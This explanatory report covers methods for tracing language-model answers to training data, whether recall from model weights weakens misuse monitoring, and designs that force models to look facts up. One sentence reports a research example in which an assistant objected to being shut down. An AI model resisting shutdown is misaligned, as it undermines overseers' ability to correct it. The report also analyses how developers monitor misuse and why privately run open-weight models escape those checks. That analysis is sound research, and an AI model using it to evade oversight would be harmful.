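Tracing an answer takes an average of 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. In one of the researchers' examples, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system highlighted the words and displayed documents that contained them. For most documents from the main stage of training, the user can also see the address of the original web page.

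A match proves the text was in the data the model trained on. It also lets a reader see the words in context, which matters if the page is a joke or a list of common errors. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it. The model might have learned about the Space Needle from pages with different wording and arrived at a common phrase by itself. When a phrase appears in thousands of documents, the ten shown are a random sample. Many of the documents shown are only loosely relevant. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, a language-model judge gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

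An auditor can learn even less from the absence of a match, because changing a word or two is enough to prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable, but did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15. Verbatim search is therefore best suited to quotations and unusual phrases. Searching for documents that mention both the Eiffel Tower and 1889 would be a simpler way to find out whether the training data contained the tower's opening year.

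### Estimating which documents influenced the answer

Neither kind of search shows what caused an answer. Testing this directly would mean removing a document from the training data, retraining the model, and seeing whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a document using a single trained model.

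The calculation starts from the loss L, which measures how improbable the model finds a piece of text. The gradient ∇L is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. For a training document z and an answer q,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

If the two gradients point the same way, learning z also made q more probable, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change.

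A model with only two weights shows what H does. Suppose the gradient of the answer is (3, 1), page A's is (2, 0) and page B's is (0, 2). Multiplying and adding gives page A a score of 3 × 2 = 6 and page B a score of 1 × 2 = 2. Suppose also that the loss curves six times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. Dividing by that curvature lowers page A's score to 1 and leaves page B's at 2, so page B now scores higher. Intuitively, the rest of the training data holds the first weight in place, so a single page can't have moved it far.

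For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that no small change in the trained weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training sequences, and concluded that typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a handful of them. In larger models, the influential text was related to the answer more by theme than by wording. For an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the top sequences for a model with 810 million parameters only shared words with the answer, such as "continue"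 and "existing". The top sequence for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay.

The researchers also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order. A page that mentions 1889 before the Eiffel Tower might therefore get almost no credit for an answer that names the tower first. They could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential sequences.

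### Influential documents often don't state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, they scored all 365 million passages in that text by their influence on the model. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the fact. The figure for ordinary keyword search with BM25 was 84.5%.

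To check that the influential passages affected the answer, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The increase was about two and a half times as large as for passages found by keyword search. The passages that lead a model to produce a fact therefore only partly overlap with those that state it.

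In one example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage that most influenced the answer was about a Californian political science professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model had apparently guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name, so the answer may have had no source in the usual sense. In larger models, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

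In the newest test, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used small models but could check the results directly. They trained a model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact (Warsaw and Poland, for example), along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the remaining text.

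Accuracy on the 3,221 facts fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, but more answers changed than this small drop suggests. The first model got about 660 facts right. The second got 261 of these wrong, but got roughly 160 others right. The gains may come from weaker competition between answers. For example, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw is less likely to rank it above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model still got about 400 of the original 660 facts right, even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that connected the two names in each fact. Some of these answers may be correct by chance, since the model only had to rank the right answer first in a list, and the search may have missed sentences with unusual spellings.

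For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, influence functions should have pointed to those sentences. On the Wikipedia model, at most 26% of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact. With one method, 66% mentioned only one half. These results aren't necessarily wrong, because a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France can still make "Paris" a more likely answer in general, but they are useless as citations. Sindlinger and colleagues also report an earlier result for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

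### What influence estimates cost

Even after Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, their index took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take up about 750 terabytes, compared with the 40 terabytes that OLMoTrace uses. The gradients are also specific to one model, so each new model requires a new index.

Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, for experiments on models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. They scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of the full data. OLMo 2's training data is about 800 times the size of the largest set they used. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and just checking the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

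Influence functions therefore aren't yet a practical way to audit a single answer from a commercial model. They are more useful for research into how models learn.

### Building a model that can be traced

A developer could instead teach the model to name its sources. In source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues proposed in 2024, each training document has an identifier, and the model learns to give that identifier with the knowledge it took from the document. Nobody had scaled this to trillions of tokens when Liu and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. It also requires changing how the model is trained, so it can't explain answers from existing models.

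The model would still generate the identifier from its weights, and could give the wrong one. But an auditor could check the identifier against a complete list and open the document, so a wrong identifier would be easier to catch than a plausible title that might not exist.

Another design fetches the training data while the model answers. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, built such a system, RETAIN, for the open model Pythia-12B. It works as follows:

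1. Convert the question into a vector and retrieve the ten closest passages from Pythia's own training data.
2. Have a trained classifier judge whether each passage contains enough information to answer the question.
3. If none does, reply "I don't know". Otherwise, give the first sufficient passage to the model and have it answer.

On trivia questions, RETAIN scored 58.6 out of 100 on a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. Pythia alone scored 30.8, and the best of the other training methods scored 40.1. Building the vector index for 207 billion tokens, a small amount of text by current standards, took ten days on three GPUs.

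RETAIN turns a recalled answer into a retrieved one and gives the auditor a passage to read. It doesn't show where the answer would have come from without that passage. Kusuma and colleagues say that users can see which training documents influence the answers, but this is true at most of the passage in the context, which the model might ignore.

Their search of the training data found answers to 10,672 of the 11,266 test questions, but Pythia on its own answered only 31% of those correctly. So an auditor who finds a fact in the training data can't conclude that the model could have recalled it.

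### One fact, thousands of documents

Even a perfect method might not trace the answer to a single source, because the opening year of the Eiffel Tower probably appears in thousands of documents. Suppose 5,000 pages give the year, and the model would have learned it from any 50 of them. Removing any one page would not change the answer, so measuring pages one at a time would show no influence from any of them, although removing all 5,000 would probably change it. The *Animorphs* example had the same problem with only two articles.

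Data from Chang and colleagues provide weak evidence for this. For facts whose two halves appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the most influential passages stated the fact. The share was lower for facts with 10,000 or more such passages. This may be because a model learns very common facts early, so another mention hardly affects the weights by the end of training. Influence scores calculated from the finished model would then miss the documents from which it first learned the fact.

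Tracing an answer to a single document should work best when few documents contain the fact, but models are also least reliable on such facts. For a common fact, an auditor could report how many training documents state it, when they date from and whether any disagree. This describes what the model could have learned from but doesn't identify a single source page, and for the year 1889 there may be no such page.

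### Who publishes the training data

All of these methods except asking the model require its training data, and most developers keep that private.

| Model | Training data | Tokens | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct (Ai2) | Ai2's own collections, including the data for post-training | 4.6 trillion | Model, data and a public tracing tool |
| Pythia-12B (EleutherAI) | A deduplicated version of the Pile | 207 billion | Model and data |
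| Models of Sindlinger and colleagues | Samples of Common Corpus, and Wikipedia | Up to 5.6 billion | Models and data |
| 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues | English C4, a collection of web pages | 160 billion | Data, the model's outputs and a viewer for influential passages |

These searches require the training data, which a developer can withhold even when it releases the model's weights. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training data of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developers of those models could run the searches themselves, and Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data. An outsider who wants to know where ChatGPT learned that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 can search the web for pages that contain the year, but can't tell which of them OpenAI used.

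## Watching for misuse when dangerous facts need no lookup

Records of search queries and page visits are useful for audits, and they can also help a company or the police notice someone who is collecting dangerous information, such as instructions for a weapon. If a language model recalls that information from its weights, there are no such records.

### The lost-signal argument

The argument that recall makes misuse harder to detect goes as follows:

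1. Someone who plans serious harm usually lacks some of the necessary facts and has to find them.
2. Finding them on the web takes many separate acts. The person types queries, opens pages, and often returns to the subject over days or weeks.
3. Other parties can record these acts, including the search engine, the websites and the internet provider.
4. An unusual pattern in those records can prompt someone to look more closely, or help investigators afterwards.
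5. A model that learned the facts in training can supply them without anyone typing a query or opening a page.
6. People who watch for misuse therefore lose a signal they would otherwise have had.

A web search can leave records with other parties, while recall produces no search records. The argument is weaker when it claims that those records would have led anyone to act. A record gives warning only if somebody examines it and can use it to tell the dangerous person from everyone else who looked up the same thing. The argument also matters less for harms that take hardly any specialist knowledge.

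The conclusion is an inference from who holds which records, not a measured result. To measure the loss, researchers would need confirmed cases of misuse and a large sample of innocent users, with search records and chat records for both groups. They could then count how many cases a monitor catches with the search records and how many without them. AI developers' reports on misuse can't replace this test, because they describe the cases the developers caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, presents selected notable cases and says they aren't typical.

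### What changes when a model replaces a search

The difference between a person searching the web and a person asking a model is easy to confuse with the difference between a model that searches and a model that answers from memory.

When a person asks a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude instead of searching the web, the chatbot's developer has the record, and the search engine and websites don't. That record may well be more revealing, because it contains the whole conversation and people often tell a chatbot what they want something for, while a search query is usually a few words long. Whether misuse becomes harder to spot overall depends on how closely the developer monitors conversations.

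Much less changes when a hosted chatbot answers from memory instead of searching. The user types the same question and gets much the same answer, and the developer can record both. A search trace would add the queries and the pages, but Amani and colleagues found that chatbots take most of their query terms from the conversation, so the queries would mostly repeat what the developer already had.

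Recall matters much more when the developer can't see the conversation, as with an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. If the model has learned a dangerous fact, the user can get it without contacting anyone. Otherwise, the user has to look elsewhere, and a search engine or website may then have a record, which could be the only one outside the user's control.

### Who holds which record

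| Arrangement | Search engine | Websites | Model's developer | User's own device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person searches the web | Queries, times, and an account or network address | Pages requested, times, and a network address | Nothing | Browsing history |
| A hosted model with search | The queries the model wrote | Requests for any pages opened, usually from a company's servers | Prompts, answers, account details and the search trace | Perhaps a copy of the chat |
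| A hosted model without search | Nothing | Nothing | Prompts, answers and account details | Perhaps a copy of the chat |
| An open-weight model run privately | Nothing | Nothing about the question, though the site that supplied the weights may have logged the download | Nothing | Prompts and answers, if the software saves them |

These are records that each party can hold. How long the party keeps them, and whether anyone reads them, varies a lot.

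A person's web searches leave traces with many parties, but most of them see only a fragment. A website's operator sees a visit to one page and can't tell what the visitor read before or afterwards. The developer of a hosted model has the questions, the answers and their order in one place, which makes a pattern of misuse easier to spot. It also means that nobody else is likely to catch a pattern the developer misses.

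Search gives a hosted model one extra safeguard. Anthropic's search comes from an outside company, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that both companies act against web addresses with illegal or prohibited content. A filter on web addresses can keep a page from reaching the model, but it can't stop the model from recalling the same content from memory.

### What a second signal is worth

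A signal, in this context, is anything that malicious users do more often than innocent ones. Its strength is the likelihood ratio

L = P(signal | malicious) / P(signal | innocent)

If two signals are independent, each multiplies the odds that an account is malicious:

odds with both signals = starting odds × L₁ × L₂

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is 100 times more likely than an innocent one to send a certain kind of prompt. The odds that an account sending such a prompt is malicious are then about 100 to 100,000, or 1 to 1,000. A monitor that flags every account that sends one would therefore find about one malicious account per 1,000 flags.

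If search records add an independent signal that a malicious user is 50 times more likely to produce than a benign one, the odds become 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, so about one flag in 21 is a true case.

The same calculation is easier to follow using numbers of accounts. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts. Each signal appears in 50% of malicious accounts, but the prompt signal appears in 0.5% of innocent accounts and the search signal in 1%.

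| | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| With the prompt signal | 500 | About 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| With both signals | 250 | About 5,000 | 1 in 21 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking every account that shows the prompt signal would take about 83,000 hours. Checking only the accounts that show both signals would take 875 hours, about six months' work for one person. A monitor like this one would work much less well without the search records.

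Reviewing only accounts that show both signals is more precise, but it would miss 250 malicious accounts, half of those flagged by the prompt signal. Using the search signal to decide which accounts to review first would be safer.

### When the signals overlap

The jump from one in 1,000 to one in 21 depends on the signals being independent, which they rarely are. An innocent person whose prompts look alarming often has a reason to search for alarming things too. A toxicology student, a crime novelist and a journalist who covers terrorism could each trigger both signals.

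The search signal's usefulness depends on how common it is among innocent accounts that already have the prompt signal. In this table, the number of malicious accounts with both signals stays at 250.

| Innocent accounts with the prompt signal that also show the search signal | Innocent accounts flagged by both | True cases among the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 1 in 101 |
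| 10% | 50,000 | 1 in 201 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 1 in 1,001 |

At 10%, the search signal makes a flag five times as likely to be right, instead of about 50 times. At 50%, it adds nothing. Signals can also overlap among malicious users, which helps the monitor slightly in this example. Even if all 500 malicious accounts with the prompt signal also showed the search signal, the share of correct flags in the 10% row would rise only from one in 201 to one in 101.

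A hosted model's own search trace probably belongs near the bottom of the table, since the model bases its queries on the prompts. Ten searches on one subject aren't independent signals either, because a student who makes one will probably make the other nine.

A signal from a different source adds more information. For example, a complaint from someone who has received threats doesn't depend on what the sender typed into a chatbot. A person's ordinary web searches are partly independent of their chatbot use.

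### What developers monitor

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes monitoring in two stages. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which looks for known illegal files. Trained staff then review what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because a message can look harmless on its own but not alongside others.

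That list doesn't mention web searches, though it ends with unspecified "other monitoring systems". Most of what it covers would be available whether or not the model had searched.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the company uses classifiers to examine users' requests and evaluate Claude's responses before or after delivery. A classifier that reads the response can catch a dangerous fact whether the model recalled it or retrieved it from a source. Other tools summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns. Anthropic also finds concerning activity through sources outside the conversations, including intelligence partners and open sources.

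In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated more widely because of the content combined with the fact that the work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm.

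Classifiers do less well when each request looks ordinary. In another case, someone used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic describes the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches as "individually mundane". In a third case, an app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on dating apps, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Investigators found more than 4,700 of these profiles, which had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A search trace might have helped a little with the purchases, but probably not with the dating apps, where the evidence was the number of accounts and what they had in common.

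Biology is especially hard because the same question can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that safe access also requires information about the account and the institution, and enough data retention to identify misuse. Even with that information, much of the activity may be innocent. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 separate research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

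Outsiders can't check these accounts, and companies tend to publish their successes. Still, the accounts suggest a developer that hosts its own model can often find a second sign of misuse when there is no search trace.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI tells law enforcement when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support, but it didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

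Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often a referral is right. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing particular figures, such as the number of referrals by country.

A mass shooting in Canada shows that detecting a warning sign isn't always enough to prevent harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Heather Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which calls for a legal framework for reporting online threats. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. In February 2026, police alleged that the same person had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

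Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister to explain the decision. The reviewers hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account. It had also found a second account belonging to the suspect, but only after the suspect's name became public.

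The system worked up to the point of human review, where reviewers had to decide whether a disturbing conversation was a plan. O'Leary's explanation does not depend on a missing record of web searches. Such a record might have helped the reviewers decide, or it might have been as ambiguous as the chat.

### Chat logs and search histories as evidence

In a Florida case from 2026, the chat log did lead to an arrest. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing USA Today, reported in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* that OpenAI had alerted the FBI to a 25-year-old man who described plans to kill his former girlfriend. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his ChatGPT messages. Officers visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of threatening messages from him, and arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years'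 probation.

The woman's screenshots were the most helpful kind of second signal because they came from another person and another service. They also showed that he had gone beyond typing threats into a chatbot. Chat logs are weaker evidence of what someone did than of what they typed. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

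The log in that case contained the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The same issue has come up in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had sent a tip to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only his queries. Rijo notes that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag.

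The missing replies would matter even more in a case about dangerous information. When a model recalls a fact from memory, its answer is the only record that it gave the fact to anyone. Investigators can't tell from the question alone whether the model complied, refused or got it wrong. If the model had searched the web, they could at least visit the page it retrieved.

Search histories have helped investigators too, usually after a crime. In 2020, an arson attack in Denver killed five members of a family. Police had no suspects, so they got a warrant for Google's records of who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to three teenagers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

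That search helped investigators because few people had any reason to look up one family's address. A search about how fires spread would have helped far less, because thousands of people might look that up for homework or out of curiosity. A language model is likely to recall this kind of general knowledge, so the searches that recall replaces are probably among the less useful ones to investigators. The model is unlikely to have memorised much about a private home, so a person would probably still have to look that up.

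Governments are asking for chatbot records more often. These are the requests that OpenAI received:

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

The earlier figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and the later ones from its *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. The totals show that investigators increasingly treat chats as a source of evidence, which offsets some of the evidence they lose when people search less. Because the totals cover all kinds of investigation, they don't measure how often anyone was looking for dangerous information.

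### Noise and the costs of watching

Defenders of the lost-signal argument can point out that even a weak signal is worth having when the possible harm is enormous. Finding one true case among 1,000 flags might justify the effort if that case were a planned mass killing. But most people who search for dangerous subjects are harmless, and their numbers can jump whenever a related story is in the news. A search log also doesn't record why someone searched. If search records mostly add people who already look suspicious for innocent reasons, the real gain is well below the one-in-21 figure.

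The argument also assumes that somebody was reading the records. In the Denver case, police asked Google for them only after the fire, so the records provided no warning. If a search engine stores queries without examining them, they can be used as evidence only after a crime. Someone who switches from a search engine to a closely monitored chatbot may therefore be more likely to attract attention.

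Every false flag also harms an innocent person. In the worked example, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 500,000 innocent people to find 500 malicious ones. Some of the innocent people could lose their accounts or get a police visit.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so the total doesn't measure dangerous behaviour. The 11% isn't the overall error rate either, because most banned users never appealed.

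People may also change what they write if they expect someone to read it. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人*, from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026), raised this concern about the Florida case. Someone with violent thoughts might stop talking about them, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer could direct that person to help. The article compares this with *Tarasoff*, the 1970s California case that required therapists to protect people their patients threaten. Patients who expect their therapist to report them may also say less. If enough users hold back, heavier monitoring could produce fewer useful warnings.

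虎嗅网 also objects to the lack of outside oversight. American law lets a company disclose a user's messages in an emergency, but doesn't set the safety standards the company should apply. OpenAI therefore decides for itself what counts as a credible threat, as it did before and after Tumbler Ridge. Search records would give companies more information for these decisions, but wouldn't make the companies more accountable.

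These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. Search records are most useful when the query is unusual, somebody is examining the records, and no better signal is available. A developer that hosts the model and reads prompts and answers often has a better signal.

### Models that run out of sight

None of those developer safeguards apply when someone runs an open-weight model privately. In the worked example, a monitor would have only the starting odds of one in 100,000 and no list of accounts to choose from.

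Criminals already use capable models of this kind. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that officials attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers had repurposed defence-testing software to find and exploit weaknesses.

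Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, without giving any technical instructions. The agent broke in after 90 minutes. Loui said such attackers trust the software around the model and "the training data in the AI model" to be enough. A less skilled attacker would once have had to read up on the methods first, and some of that reading might have left a trail. Loui's account doesn't show that this attacker would have done so, or that anyone would have noticed.

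The NCSC's warning supports only part of the lost-signal argument. It confirms that attackers use cheap open models, but the officials didn't separate those attacks from ones that used resold access to hosted models, and they drew on incidents that organisations had noticed and reported. The attackers also weren't necessarily learning anything secret. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools "provide no new capability".

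Defenders can also detect a cyberattack in progress, even if they missed the preparation. An automated attack has to probe the victim's systems, and the NCSC officials noted that doing this quickly and on a large scale creates a lot of "noise" that defenders can track. Other kinds of harm may give the victim no warning until it is too late. For those, watchers depend more on earlier signs, such as an attempt to buy controlled materials, so losing the record of someone's research matters more.

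Few operations stay completely hidden, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that malicious groups typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of their work. Anthropic investigated one group that was using Claude to build electronic warfare software and had connected it to a model on the group's own internal network. Anthropic could learn about the private model because the group was also using Claude. When several companies each hold part of the evidence, sharing it can reveal a pattern that none would see alone.

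Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor what people ask it. The developer has more control before release and can, for example, leave hazardous material out of the training data. Anyone who wanted that material would then have to find it elsewhere, and a search engine or website might again record the attempt.

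## Making a system look facts up, and what that costs

A developer who wants a record of where facts came from can build a system that has to look them up, either by blocking every claim that has no source or by training the model to fetch facts instead of memorising them. A developer who worries about only some facts, such as those that would help someone make a weapon, can leave them out of the training data.

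### Requiring a source for every claim

*Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, proposes the strictest rule. Under this rule, a system in a factual setting may state a claim only if it can point to identified evidence that entails it. Otherwise it must abstain. Ordinary RAG gives the model extra text but still lets it add facts from its weights.

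The argument starts from the premise that models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, so their weights are no longer a reliable guide to where a fact came from. A fluent claim can still look well grounded, and a safety certificate could then lend authority to answers that nobody can verify, for example in healthcare. The conclusion doesn't really depend on machine-written text, because the weights don't record the sources of facts that people wrote either.

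To enforce the rule, the paper separates generating text from authorising claims, so that the model's weights can propose a claim but can't approve it. The paper also introduces a measure of ungrounded claims, the Parametric Leakage Ratio. A simple version would be

leakage = (factual claims stated without supporting evidence) / (all factual claims stated)

In the earlier example, two of the five claims about the Eiffel Tower lacked support, so the leakage is 40%. The rule would remove both, reducing the leakage to zero. But both claims were true. The tower was the world's tallest structure until 1930, and its original permit ran for 20 years.

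An imperfect checker makes this loss worse. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 claims, 900 of which have supporting evidence, and the checker judges 85% of the supported claims and 85% of the unsupported ones correctly.

| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 765 | 135 |
| Unsupported claims | 15 | 85 |

The share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to about 2%, but the reader also loses 135 claims that had good evidence.

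Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false claim does. If a true claim is worth 1 and a false one costs c, stating a claim that is true with probability p pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for p is 90%. A large model's memory of the year the Eiffel Tower opened is easily reliable enough, but its memory of the dose of a rarely used drug may not be. The proposed rule ignores p and requires only evidence. That makes sense where nobody can estimate p well, but where somebody can, the rule rejects reliable answers that lack evidence.

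Parcalabescu, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, makes a practical case for abstaining. If a system gets nine answers in ten right and nothing marks the wrong one, someone has to check all ten. If it instead replies that its documents don't settle the tenth question, the other nine answers become much more useful, even though the system answers no more questions correctly than before. This example assumes that the system declines only the question it would have got wrong, but real systems also decline questions they would have answered correctly.

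The rule also tests whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the model got the claim from that source. A claim recalled from memory can therefore pass with a citation that misstates its origin, as Abbas and colleagues showed.

### Training a model to fetch facts

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, went further and tried to stop the model from memorising facts at all. They and others now call these systems limited-memory language models. Building and running one takes four steps:

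1. Have GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Eiffel Tower, opening year) → 1889.
2. Train a smaller model on a cleaned version of this markup, and have it mark up the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The facts it finds, 54.6 million of them, go into a database.
3. Insert a lookup into the text wherever a marked fact appears. Train the new model to predict this text, but don't train it to predict the values that the lookups return.
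4. When the finished model generates a lookup, have software find the closest match in the database and add its value to the context.

The third step is what keeps facts out of the weights, because it leaves some positions out of the training loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens), summed over every position t outside M

Here M is the set of positions that hold returned values. In ordinary training, every sentence that gives the tower's opening year trains the model to predict "1889". When the year is a returned value, it adds nothing to the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. The model still learns to look up the opening year, because the query counts towards the loss, and it learns to use the returned value.

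The largest model had 382 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues had it write short biographies and measured the share of facts that a trusted source supported. The share was 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A small model with a database can therefore come close to a model about 18 times its size, though roughly two thirds of the facts in its biographies lacked support.

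The comparison with RAG is less clear. With a model of 355 million parameters, the new method scored 23.9% on biographies and RAG scored 20.1%. RAG did much better at completing short factual statements, scoring 75.8% against 58.7%. The RAG system also seems to have used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which hadn't trained on the same Wikipedia text, so the two systems weren't quite comparable.

### Queries that nobody can read

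Facts that don't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value are hard to store in such a database. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the triples with short stretches of ordinary text, each linked to its source document. The model produces a special token instead of writing a query, and software then finds the stored fact whose vector is closest to the hidden state at that point and inserts its text.

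The new method uses fewer tokens than the older one because the model doesn't have to write out a question before every lookup. Each lookup adds only one token plus the text it returns. Facts in the new format also seem easier to find. On PopQA, a 360-million-parameter model scored 46.5 with the new method and 26.6 with the older one.

An auditor could see in the log which fact was retrieved and trace it to a source document, but couldn't read the query, because it would be a list of numbers. A monitor that scans for dangerous words would therefore have to check the returned text instead of the query.

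Feldman and colleagues also tested their model with lookups blocked. The table gives scores out of 100 for the version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, with a store of about 240 million facts from Wikipedia.

| Test | With lookup | Lookup blocked | Ordinary model, same training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
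| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that the method moves factual knowledge out of the weights. The TriviaQA and T-REx results support this, because the model scores well below an ordinary one when lookups are blocked, but the PopQA result doesn't, because there it did nearly as well as the ordinary model without lookups. On the PopQA questions, the store mostly added facts that a model of this size wouldn't have learned anyway.

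*KARLA* (2026) presents a method for people who already have a database of facts. It cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, its model of 360 million parameters could store about 720 million bits, or three bits for each of the 240 million facts in the database. Three bits can distinguish only eight possibilities, so the model could not have memorised all the facts.

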